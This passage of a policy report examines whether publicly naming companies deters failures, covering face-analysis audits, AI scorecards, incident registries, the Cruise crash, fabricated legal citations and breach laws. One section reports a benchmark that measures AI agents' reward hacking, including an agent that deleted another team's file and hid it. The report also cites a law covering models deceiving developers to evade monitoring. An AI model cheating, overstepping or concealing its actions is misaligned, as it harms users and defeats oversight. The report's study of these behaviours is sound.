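Amazon's gap on male and female labels was 31 points in August 2018. After Raji and Buolamwini published that figure, Amazon released a new version, which had a gap of half a point on the celebrity photographs. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because the photographs differ, but Amazon, like the other three companies, improved after being named. Clarifai, which nobody had named, still had a gap of 19 points. These results are better evidence that naming mattered than the 2018 comparison alone.

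The audits appear to have changed little else. On guessing age, which no public audit had covered, Microsoft and Amazon both had accuracy gaps of about 29 points between groups, and did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks outsiders have tested. However, the four groups in the collection differ in average age, from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned men, which could explain part of the gap. Nobody measured the age gap before 2019, so it may also have been shrinking slowly. Clarifai's smaller gap does not show better performance, since its program guessed age correctly only 55 per cent of the time.

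A much larger test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2019 also found disparities. It examined 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. *Two-Face* (2021), another audit of commercial systems, notes that follow-up studies kept finding disparities after the first audit.

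### Why a score invites work on the score

An audit examines only part of a company's conduct, and the public sees only that part. Suppose a developer sells software for five face analysis tasks, each with a 30-point accuracy gap between groups, and closing each gap costs $1m. If the audit covers only the labelling of faces as male or female, the developer can remove the entire published gap for $1m while the other four remain. Closing those would cost another $4m and change nothing that customers or journalists can see, so a manager who cares only about reputation would leave them.

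A company can also raise its score without improving its product. IBM ran its own version of the *Gender Shades* test and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. The difference arose largely because IBM counted only cases where its program was at least 99 per cent confident. IBM's figure might be useful to a customer who discards uncertain answers, but it leaves out the faces that were harder for the program to classify.

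A developer can also train its system on the test. Raji and colleagues drew their celebrity pictures from a public collection and expected companies to train on it eventually, which would make the test worthless. Auditors can keep a test secret to prevent this, but then the public can't check their work and has to trust the score.

Finally, a company can make itself harder to test. In September 2019 IBM removed face recognition from its public service, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall after the 2019 audit named it. Raji and colleagues count this partly as a success, because it stopped software makers from using a flawed product. But business customers might still be using the product, and outsiders could no longer test it easily. Both moves lower p, the chance of exposure in the first section's inequality.

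The larger retreat came in June 2020, when IBM left the face recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to police. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, links these decisions to George Floyd's murder the month before and to rising public resistance to biometric surveillance. It adds that Microsoft decided to retire gender classification. Letters from shareholders, civil rights groups and Senator Kamala Harris had cited the audits' figures. But the companies acted on police sales more than two years after *Gender Shades* and within weeks of mass protests, so the protests mostly explain the timing.

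### Scoring promises to the White House

Auditors could test face analysis products by running photographs through them and counting the errors. But much of what people want from the largest AI developers, such as careful safety testing or good security, happens inside the company, so anyone compiling a scorecard usually has to rely on what the company has published about it.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on documents public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, and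 Apple, which had much less time to act, came last with 13 per cent.

The lowest marks were for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Companies averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. Some of the 16 also do little model development, so they have few weights to guard. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no such products. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child exploitation.

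This scorecard was based on what companies had chosen to publish. A year after the first seven signatories made their promises, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* questioned them directly, and six replied. She found progress on safety testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information. Neither exercise can show that scoring changed anything, since Wang and colleagues published only one edition and had no earlier one to compare it with. They also do not claim that the promises changed conduct, and they recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did differently.

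### The rise and fall of the transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions, enough to show how scores have changed.

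| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers collected public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers collected documents on six | 40.7 | 95 |

Part of the 2024 rise can be traced to the index itself. Every company that appeared in both editions published something new, and companies in the 2024 edition released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. They released it in reports written for the index, some after months of discussion with its researchers. Part of the gain came from the change of method, which let companies clarify matters on which they had been silent. Several, for instance, explained that they used no human labour to create training data, which raised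 their scores without any change in their practices. That is a fair result for an index of transparency, but it does not show that the companies had become more careful.

The drop from 58 to 40.7 in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added new companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Companies in both editions also fell, some by a little (Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5 and Google by 6) and others by much more (OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37). Part of the drop came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

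Among the six companies present in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Their fall suggests that a public ranking does not steadily shame companies into openness, since the leaders had the most to lose by slipping. Public attention may have faded, or the commercial value of secrecy may have grown faster than the embarrassment of a low score.

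The five scored companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five ranked in the middle of the 2025 table, which suggests to Wan and colleagues that large companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 points each, so the prospect of coming last does not motivate every company. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for the documents that earn points in the index. This fits the pattern among British financial firms, whose reputations suffered when their own customers had reason to care.

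An index can also influence companies indirectly, through policymakers and campaigners. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 edition informed the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. Wang and colleagues summarise research on an older index of technology companies' respect for users' rights. That research drew on interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy material. If these accounts are right, a ranking may help bring about binding rules for companies even when it has no visible effect on their scores.

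The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has a panel of outside experts review what companies do about safety and give them letter grades for its AI Safety Index. A panel can give little credit to a document that meets the wording of a criterion but has no substance, while a yes-or-no indicator may reward it. But a company with a poor grade can blame the graders' opinions, and changes to the panel or criteria make grades from different years hard to compare. As with the other scorecards, a better grade would not by itself show that the grading caused the improvement.

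### Testing for cheating

The newest scoreboard, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, again tests the products. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched it on 1 December 2026. It combines results from 17 safety benchmarks, or standard tests, on topics such as whether a model will help with chemical weapons and how often it flatters users. The results that drew attention concern reward hacking, in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, cheats to complete an ordinary job.

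*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated work settings, repeating each variant five times. Tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected both count as cheating. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

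| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between the two OpenAI models means very little, but the difference between 4 and 51 per cent is too large to dismiss. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This precaution is sensible because Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they studied adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. Because the items are private, a developer that disputes its score cannot rerun the test, though Gray Swan publishes its methodology and invites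 reports of errors.

Within two days, news of the ranking had appeared in Faisal's article on a Pakistani site and in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) on a Ukrainian one. Both headlines lead with how rarely OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents cheat, and neither names the companies at the bottom. For someone who reads only the headlines, the ranking works less as shaming than as an award to the winners, the gentler form of pressure that Yadin describes.

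Naming ought to work well here, because the person most likely to suffer when an agent cheats is the customer using it. According to InternetUA, one of the tracker's purposes is to help businesses judge the risks of using particular models. By the reasoning of Armour and colleagues, a high cheating rate should hurt a developer more than a poor mark for guarding model weights, because the theft of weights would mostly harm people who are not its customers.

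It is too early to trace any change to the tracker. A future fall in cheating would not prove that the tracker worked, because rates seem to have been falling before anyone published the table. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen, both from November 2026, cheated far less than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, though part of that difference may reflect the type of model, since Google uses the name Flash for faster and cheaper ones. The tracker would deserve credit only if the lowest-ranked developers improved faster than before, and did so on kinds of cheating that Gray Swan does not test as well as on those it does.

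## Public registries of AI incidents

An incident registry records harm that has already occurred, along with who built and who used the AI system involved. Audits and scorecards, by contrast, cover only the products and promises that their authors choose to examine. Three public registries cover AI of every kind: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy.

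### How an event and a company get into a registry

The AI researcher Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database so that developers could learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. Anyone can submit a news article or public document through a web form, and editors review it before it appears. But by May 2024, four named people had submitted half of the database's 657 incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). The most prolific, Daniel Atherton, is now one of the database's editors.

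Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an event qualifies if an AI system contributed to harm that would probably not have happened in the same way without the system. Near misses also qualify, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, that is a near miss, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not. Routine outages don't qualify, even if many users complain.

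Each entry has separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. Editors may not guess the developer from the style of an output or from a product's popularity. Titles should contain words such as "reportedly" or "allegedly" unless the company has admitted the event or a court or regulator has made a finding. A claim settled without an admission is still an allegation. The labels can still mislead. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that, in one case, the database lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited its AI system as deployers.

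The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public resource. It has the widest scope of the three because it includes controversies as well as incidents. In a companion paper, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), Agarwal and Nene point out that the repository lists smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste that Microsoft dumped from another data centre. Neither is a failure of an AI system, though the companies may deserve blame for both.

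The OECD's monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant news. Incidents have caused harm, while hazards could plausibly lead to it. The OECD says in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that it does not verify what the articles report and that listing an event is not an endorsement.

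| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC Repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How entries arrive | Public submissions that editors review | Public submissions that editors review | Language models select them from the news |
| What counts | Harm or near harm | Harm, possible harm and controversies | Actual harm (incidents) and plausible harm (hazards) |
| Where company names appear | Fields for alleged developer and deployer | Fields for developer and deployer | Summaries and linked news articles |
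| How responses enter the record | Companies may submit one, and editors attach others | The entry has a field for them | Through news articles from the first few days |

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones may appear as a separate event. If a company clears its name a month later, the coverage may therefore not be linked to the original accusation.

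The AI Incident Database gives companies more opportunity to respond. Its page *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* invites any listed organisation to submit a statement or contact the editors. A good response explains what happened and why, and how the organisation will repair the harm and prevent a repeat. One model is the security firm Knightscope's report on a patrol robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a California shopping centre in 2016, although the page notes that the report said little about preventing another collision.

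### How companies respond

Companies rarely take up the invitation to respond. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and their 4,743 attached reports. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. Only five of these met the database's own definition, which required an official public statement from the developer or deployer. None appeared to have come directly from a company. The other 158 were mostly reactions from other people, such as victims and lawmakers, or spokespeople's remarks to journalists, which often blamed a customer or supplier.

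The study's best-known finding is that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Its percentages translate into these approximate figures.

| Who was responsible | Incidents | With a tagged response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation both built and used the system | 433 | 16 | 4% |
| Neither developer nor deployer known | 90 | 14 | 15% |
| All other incidents | 439 | 18 | 4% |

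Incidents whose culprits were unknown drew responses about four times as often as those where a single organisation was plainly responsible. Four-fifths of the first group involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims and lawmakers, so the higher rate does not mean that anonymity produces accountability. In one case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of female classmates. Parents organised, one victim lobbied in Washington, and state lawmakers promised legislation, all in an effort to create a means of redress where none existed.

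Timing may also explain part of the gap. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, when deepfakes were becoming common, so deepfake incidents were probably more likely than older incidents to be added while editors were looking for responses.

Some of the study's comparisons suggest that a company's response depends partly on the victim's power. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but it opened an investigation within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. Companies also gave more substantial responses where a regulator or an existing law applied. These are individual cases, but they fit the evidence from British financial firms, where harming people who had no business to withdraw cost a company little.

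Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next*, found far more responses because they counted nearly any action that anyone took after an incident. They used a language model to read one news article for each of 9,705 entries: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD. About 71 per cent of the articles mentioned a response. Popchanovska and colleagues had added nine kinds of response, such as product restrictions, legal action, financial remedies, investigations and denials, to an existing list of safety measures. More than three-quarters of the entries with a response included at least one of these nine. They warn that an article mentioning a response doesn't show that the company carried it out or that it worked. They also treat denial as harmful in itself, because it delays the information that regulators and courts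 need.

Neither study measures deterrence. A company counts as responsive if it issues an empty apology, but not if it quietly repairs its product. Detecting specific deterrence would require comparing the later conduct of listed companies with that of similar companies whose failures never entered a registry. Even then, the registry's effect would be hard to isolate, because the database mostly collects events that the press has already reported. For the same reason, a registry probably does little to make exposure more likely. It may increase the reputational damage by keeping old stories searchable and showing customers that a failure was one of many by the same company.

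The number of entries in a registry is a poor measure of a company's safety or culpability. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database listed Tesla as deployer in 39 incidents and Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned mainly by General Motors, in 12. But Tesla had far more vehicles. In late 2023 it recalled about two million cars over its driver-assistance software, while Cruise recalled its whole fleet of 950 robotaxis. Relative to fleet size, Cruise had more than 600 times as many entries. That comparison is also unfair, because a robotaxi drives all day without a human and a Tesla owner may seldom turn the software on. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to treat counts as measures of culpability or safety without a measure of exposure and an account of gaps in coverage, which headlines are unlikely to include.

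### Learning and exposure

The AI Incident Database is modelled on incident reporting in aviation, which gets much of its information by protecting the people who provide it. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes names and other identifying details before publishing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, has agreed not to use the reports against them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

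NASA's aviation reporting system works because NASA has no power to punish, and the people who file reports know things that no journalist could find out. But it cannot be used to shame anyone, because the names are not public. Even if they were, the reports could not support a ranking of airlines because, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes, NASA states that voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common.

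The AI Incident Database names companies, but its critics complain that it has too little technical detail for engineers to avoid repeating the failures. Its operators ask the named companies for the missing detail, which they almost never supply. It is hard for one registry to blame companies publicly and also get them to disclose information voluntarily.

US road safety law makes some incident reporting mandatory. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver-assistance systems. It publishes the reports with company names, but companies can ask to keep parts of a report confidential. For years Tesla withheld the descriptions of how its crashes happened, so readers learned that a Tesla had crashed but not why. NHTSA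 also warns against using the raw numbers to compare companies, since the reports do not include how far each company's vehicles have driven.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

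NHTSA's order then gave companies one day to report a serious crash and ten days to update the report. Cruise met the deadlines, but its written reports did not mention the dragging. According to an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, many employees already knew about it. Staff had planned to rely on the video to inform officials, but in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the playback, and nobody described what it showed. The investigators blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive.

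California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5m over the incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

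The omission came to light because the car had recorded the event, a person had been badly hurt, and several agencies were investigating the same crash. Few AI failures leave so much evidence. If a company's software wrongly rejects job applicants, the company may hold the only records. A registry that publishes what companies report about themselves could make honest companies look worse than those that leave things out.

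Public naming can give developers a strong incentive to hide incidents. Suppose that exposure of an incident would cost the first section's invented developer $45m in reputation, and that outsiders have a one-in-five chance of discovering an incident it hides. If every report is published under the company's name, reporting costs $45m for certain, while hiding costs an average of $9m plus a fifth of any penalty for concealment. The penalty would have to exceed $180m for reporting to be cheaper. If reports stay confidential, the developer faces about the same risk of exposure either way, so reporting costs it only whatever action the regulator takes.

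Public reports would deter more incidents if companies filed them honestly, but publicity gives companies the strongest reason not to. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot's commentary on a proposed AI reporting system, suggests keeping reports confidential by default and publishing the lessons. It adds that the company involved should not be the only judge of what is safe to publish.

### Confidential reports in AI law

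Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require incident reports that the public does not see. The table lists the main reporting duties, drawing on the statutes and on *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | To whom | Start date | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, roughly the developer | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 in the original timetable | No public register of incidents |
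| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 August 2025 | No public register of incidents |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, which train the largest models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | The state Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | 1 January 2026 | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
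| New York, RAISE Act | Developers with more than $500m in annual revenue | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | No public list of incidents by company |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk AI systems to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. A duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems has little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

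Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which takes effect on the same day as New York's. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the main new requirement is that large frontier developers undergo annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records might find omissions like Cruise's, which came to light only because of outside evidence.

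The state laws cover far fewer events than the registries do. California's "critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, but only if the theft or loss of control kills or injures somebody. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody has been hurt. New York had planned to require at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage, but adopted California's definition instead. The Grok images of January 2026 would probably not have been reportable under either definition. The EU's definition is broader because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but the reporting duty mostly covers only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

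Under these laws, a company that reports an incident loses little reputation unless the news gets out some other way. The pressure has to come from regulators, whose fines are modest for companies of this size. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers, puts New York's maximum at $1m for a first violation. That may be enough to get companies to report confidentially, but it would be far too little if the reports were public. Other frontier developers learn only what regulators choose to pass on, so the laws do little to deter them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public, which would leave room for registries that name companies.

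### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that generative AI invented, most often citations to nonexistent cases. It avoids the weakness of unproven allegations because it includes a case only if a judge or tribunal found, or at least strongly implied, that someone relied on such material. Each entry lists the case, the court, the kind of fabrication and any penalty. The people listed have had a chance to respond before a judge, which companies in the AI Incident Database may never get.

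The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Newspapers around the world reported it. Naming should have been relatively likely to deter carelessness among lawyers, because they read court decisions and depend on their reputations. Yet Charlotin's database held about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 that November, and passed 1,000 during 2026. In autumn 2025 he told reporters that the pace had risen from about two cases a week to two or three a day.

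Some judges have concluded that fines and embarrassment do not work. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 Alabama case about citations fabricated by AI, Judge Anna Manasco observed that if they did, there would be fewer such cases to cite. She removed three lawyers from the case and ordered them to give a copy of her decision to their clients, opposing lawyers and the judges in all their other pending cases. The order informed the people best placed to impose consequences on the lawyers, rather than leaving the shaming to news coverage.

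Her inference is hasty, though, because a rising number of cases doesn't show that the risk per filing is rising. Suppose people used AI for 100,000 court filings in one year and one in 1,000 led to a finding of fabrication, for a total of 100 cases. If three years later they used it for two million filings and the rate had fallen to one in 4,000, there would be 500 cases. Deterrence would have cut the rate by three-quarters while the count rose fivefold. Courts and opposing lawyers have also learned to check citations, so they catch a larger share of fabrications.

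Many of the people in the database represented themselves, often because they could not afford a lawyer. They have no professional reputation to lose, have probably never heard of *Mata*, and may not know that a chatbot can invent a convincing case. The growth in their filings therefore provides little evidence of whether naming deters lawyers.

Lawyers may underestimate the risk. Tests of earlier general-purpose models, which Popchanovska and colleagues cite, found errors in 58 to 88 per cent of answers to questions about US federal cases, and specialist legal research tools were wrong more than 17 per cent of the time. As the tools improve, a lawyer who has checked fifty correct citations has less reason to check the next. If checking a brief takes two hours, worth $800, and the lawyer thinks there is a one-in-500 chance of being caught with a fake citation, the fine and lost reputation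 together would have to exceed $400,000 to make checking worthwhile. Prestigious firms have more reputation to lose, but they sometimes still make the error. One AI Incident Database entry, whose title the editors use as a model, covers AI-generated errors in an emergency bankruptcy motion by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in the United States.

A better test would follow the design of Johnson's study of workplace safety, comparing lawyers near a well-publicised sanction with similar lawyers elsewhere, before and after the news. It would need counts of both fabrications and AI-assisted filings, and courts do not routinely collect the latter.

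Court sanctions also name only the person who signed the filing, who is the deployer in this report's terms and had a duty to check it. The developer of the tool that generated the fake case is often unknown, and the AI Incident Database's rules forbid editors from guessing. These cases may teach lawyers to check their citations, but they put little public pressure on developers to build tools that fabricate fewer of them.

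## Laws that make companies disclose their own failures

Under most AI laws, companies' incident reports go to a regulator and are kept from the public. Data breach laws require companies to tell the people whose personal data was stolen. California's law, the first in the United States, took effect in 2003, and by 2018 all fifty states had one. Researchers therefore have two decades of evidence on the effects of making companies disclose their own failures.

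### Letters about stolen data

When outsiders get hold of people's personal information, such as names with Social Security numbers, the organisation that held it must write to those people. Legislators wanted these letters to reduce identity theft, in which a criminal uses someone else's details to borrow money or claim benefits. The letters could do this in two ways. First, recipients can protect themselves, for instance by asking credit agencies to freeze their records so that nobody can open an account in their name. Second, and this is the only way that involves naming and shaming, companies have a reason to invest in security to avoid the bad publicity that sending the letters brings, as well as the cost of call centres and free credit monitoring.

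Breach counts cannot show whether data breach disclosure laws work, because companies kept most breaches secret before the laws required disclosure, so the number of known breaches rises when a law takes effect. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) instead counted identity theft, using complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, between 2002 and 2009. By 2009, 45 states had adopted laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states with and without a law. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

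States with more identity theft did not adopt the laws sooner, which makes the comparison fairer. But the complaints covered identity theft of every kind, including cases that began with a stolen wallet or stolen post. In one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, businesses had controlled the stolen information in only 35 per cent of cases. A modest effect on a minority of cases is hard to separate from other changes in the total number of complaints. The study also could not establish whether victims had protected themselves or companies had improved their security.

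Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023) compares the provisions that states added to the basic duty to notify. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built an artificial comparison state, a weighted average of states without the provision. Kesari chose the weights so that its past rate of identity theft matched the real state's as closely as possible. The estimated effect is the difference between the two states' rates after adoption.

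| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Company must also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Company must also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Law sets a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Victims may sue | −3.4% |
| Duty covers encrypted data if the thief may have the key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

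Notifying a regulator had a larger effect than notifying victims alone. Only six states post these notices online, so public embarrassment probably explains little of the difference. A state attorney general can investigate, sue and order a company to help victims, and a credit agency can offer to freeze victims' records. Kesari concludes that market pressure alone is unlikely to deter breaches, and that provisions meant to punish companies through their reputations may backfire. The largest reduction in the table, however, came from the rule on encrypted data, which Kesari classes as an incentive for better security.

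Other studies' results differ on several provisions. Sullivan and Maniff, whose work Kesari discusses, found that deadlines and encryption rules were associated with more identity theft. Greenwood and Vaaler found that the laws reduced neither breaches nor identity theft. But Sullivan and Maniff agreed with Kesari that notifying regulators and credit agencies helps, so that finding is better supported than the exact percentages.

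### Notice fatigue

The last row of Kesari's table shows that reported identity theft rose in states where companies must report every breach. This is surprising because these companies cannot hide a serious breach by calling it harmless.

Notice fatigue could explain the rise. The privacy scholar Fred Cate argued in 2005 that people who receive too many notices may stop responding to them. In a hypothetical case, a woman who gets one letter a year, about a serious breach, has a 60 per cent chance of freezing her credit record. If the law adds nine letters a year about trivial breaches, she may start throwing most of her letters away, and the chance that she acts on the serious one may fall to 10 per cent.

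Kesari did not test whether people read their letters, so this explanation is a guess. Extra letters might also have led more victims to complain to the FTC without any increase in theft, though Kesari doubts this because the basic duty to notify did not have that effect.

Public reports of AI failures could have the same problem. If developers had to announce every wrong answer a chatbot gave, few readers would notice the dangerous ones. Requiring announcements only for serious failures would reduce their number, but a company that judges severity itself has an incentive to call its failures minor. Sending all reports to a regulator that decides what the public needs to know would avoid both problems, provided the regulator had enough staff to read them.

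### Whether customers punish a breach

Breach laws give companies a reason to improve security largely because customers are expected to leave a careless company. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether they do, using the breach at Home Depot, the largest home improvement chain in the United States. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been stealing customers' card details from the company's tills. Home Depot later estimated that they had taken 56 million card numbers over several months, making this the largest breach at a retailer up to then.

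The breach affected every Home Depot store at once, so no untouched stores could serve as a comparison. The researchers instead compared stores by their distance from the company's main rival, Lowe's. Of the 302 stores they studied, 188 had a Lowe's within three miles, which made it easier for customers to switch. If customers were punishing Home Depot, sales should have fallen at those stores relative to the other 114. Debit card records from one large bank, covering 20 weeks around the announcement, showed no such fall in sales or visits. The result held for distance cutoffs from one mile to six.

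The estimated effect on sales is almost exactly zero, but its margin of error runs from a fall of about 16 per cent to a rise of about 19 per cent. The number of visits is more informative, since it rules out a relative fall of more than about 5 per cent. The method would also miss any loss that was equal in both groups, for instance if people everywhere put off buying a new kitchen. An earlier study that Hydari and colleagues cite did find that customers spent less in the breached part of a retailer's business, although many moved to another part of the same business and the effect faded.

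Home Depot's customers probably lost little money, which may explain why the result differs from the event studies of British financial firms, in which companies that harmed their own customers lost a good deal of reputation. American law makes it hard for card issuers to charge customers for a thief's purchases, so banks paid for much of the fraud, and customers with replacement cards had little reason to shop elsewhere. Hydari and colleagues add that shoppers can learn little from one breach about where the next will happen.

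Home Depot did not seem to expect a boycott. When it warned investors about its breach, it listed the costs of lawsuits, liabilities and repairs but not lost sales. It also had not learned enough from Target's embarrassment the year before, when criminals used closely related software against that retailer in a widely reported breach.

Liability seems to have been a stronger incentive for banks. Hydari and colleagues recount the security researcher Ross Anderson's comparison of British and American banks in the early 1990s. British banks could insist that their systems were infallible and blame customers for disputed withdrawals. American banks had to bear the loss, and they had better security and spent less on it.

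### What Uber gained by hiding

Uber, the ride-hailing company, hid an entire data breach, going further than Cruise, which left part of a crash out of its reports. In late 2016 two hackers copied Uber's data on 57 million riders and drivers, including the licence numbers of about 600,000 American drivers. State laws required Uber to tell those drivers. Instead, its security team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report flaws, and had them sign confidentiality agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach.

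A new chief executive made the breach public in November 2017, about a year after Uber learned of it. In September 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148m to settle claims by state attorneys general, a case Kesari cites as an example of states acting together. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.

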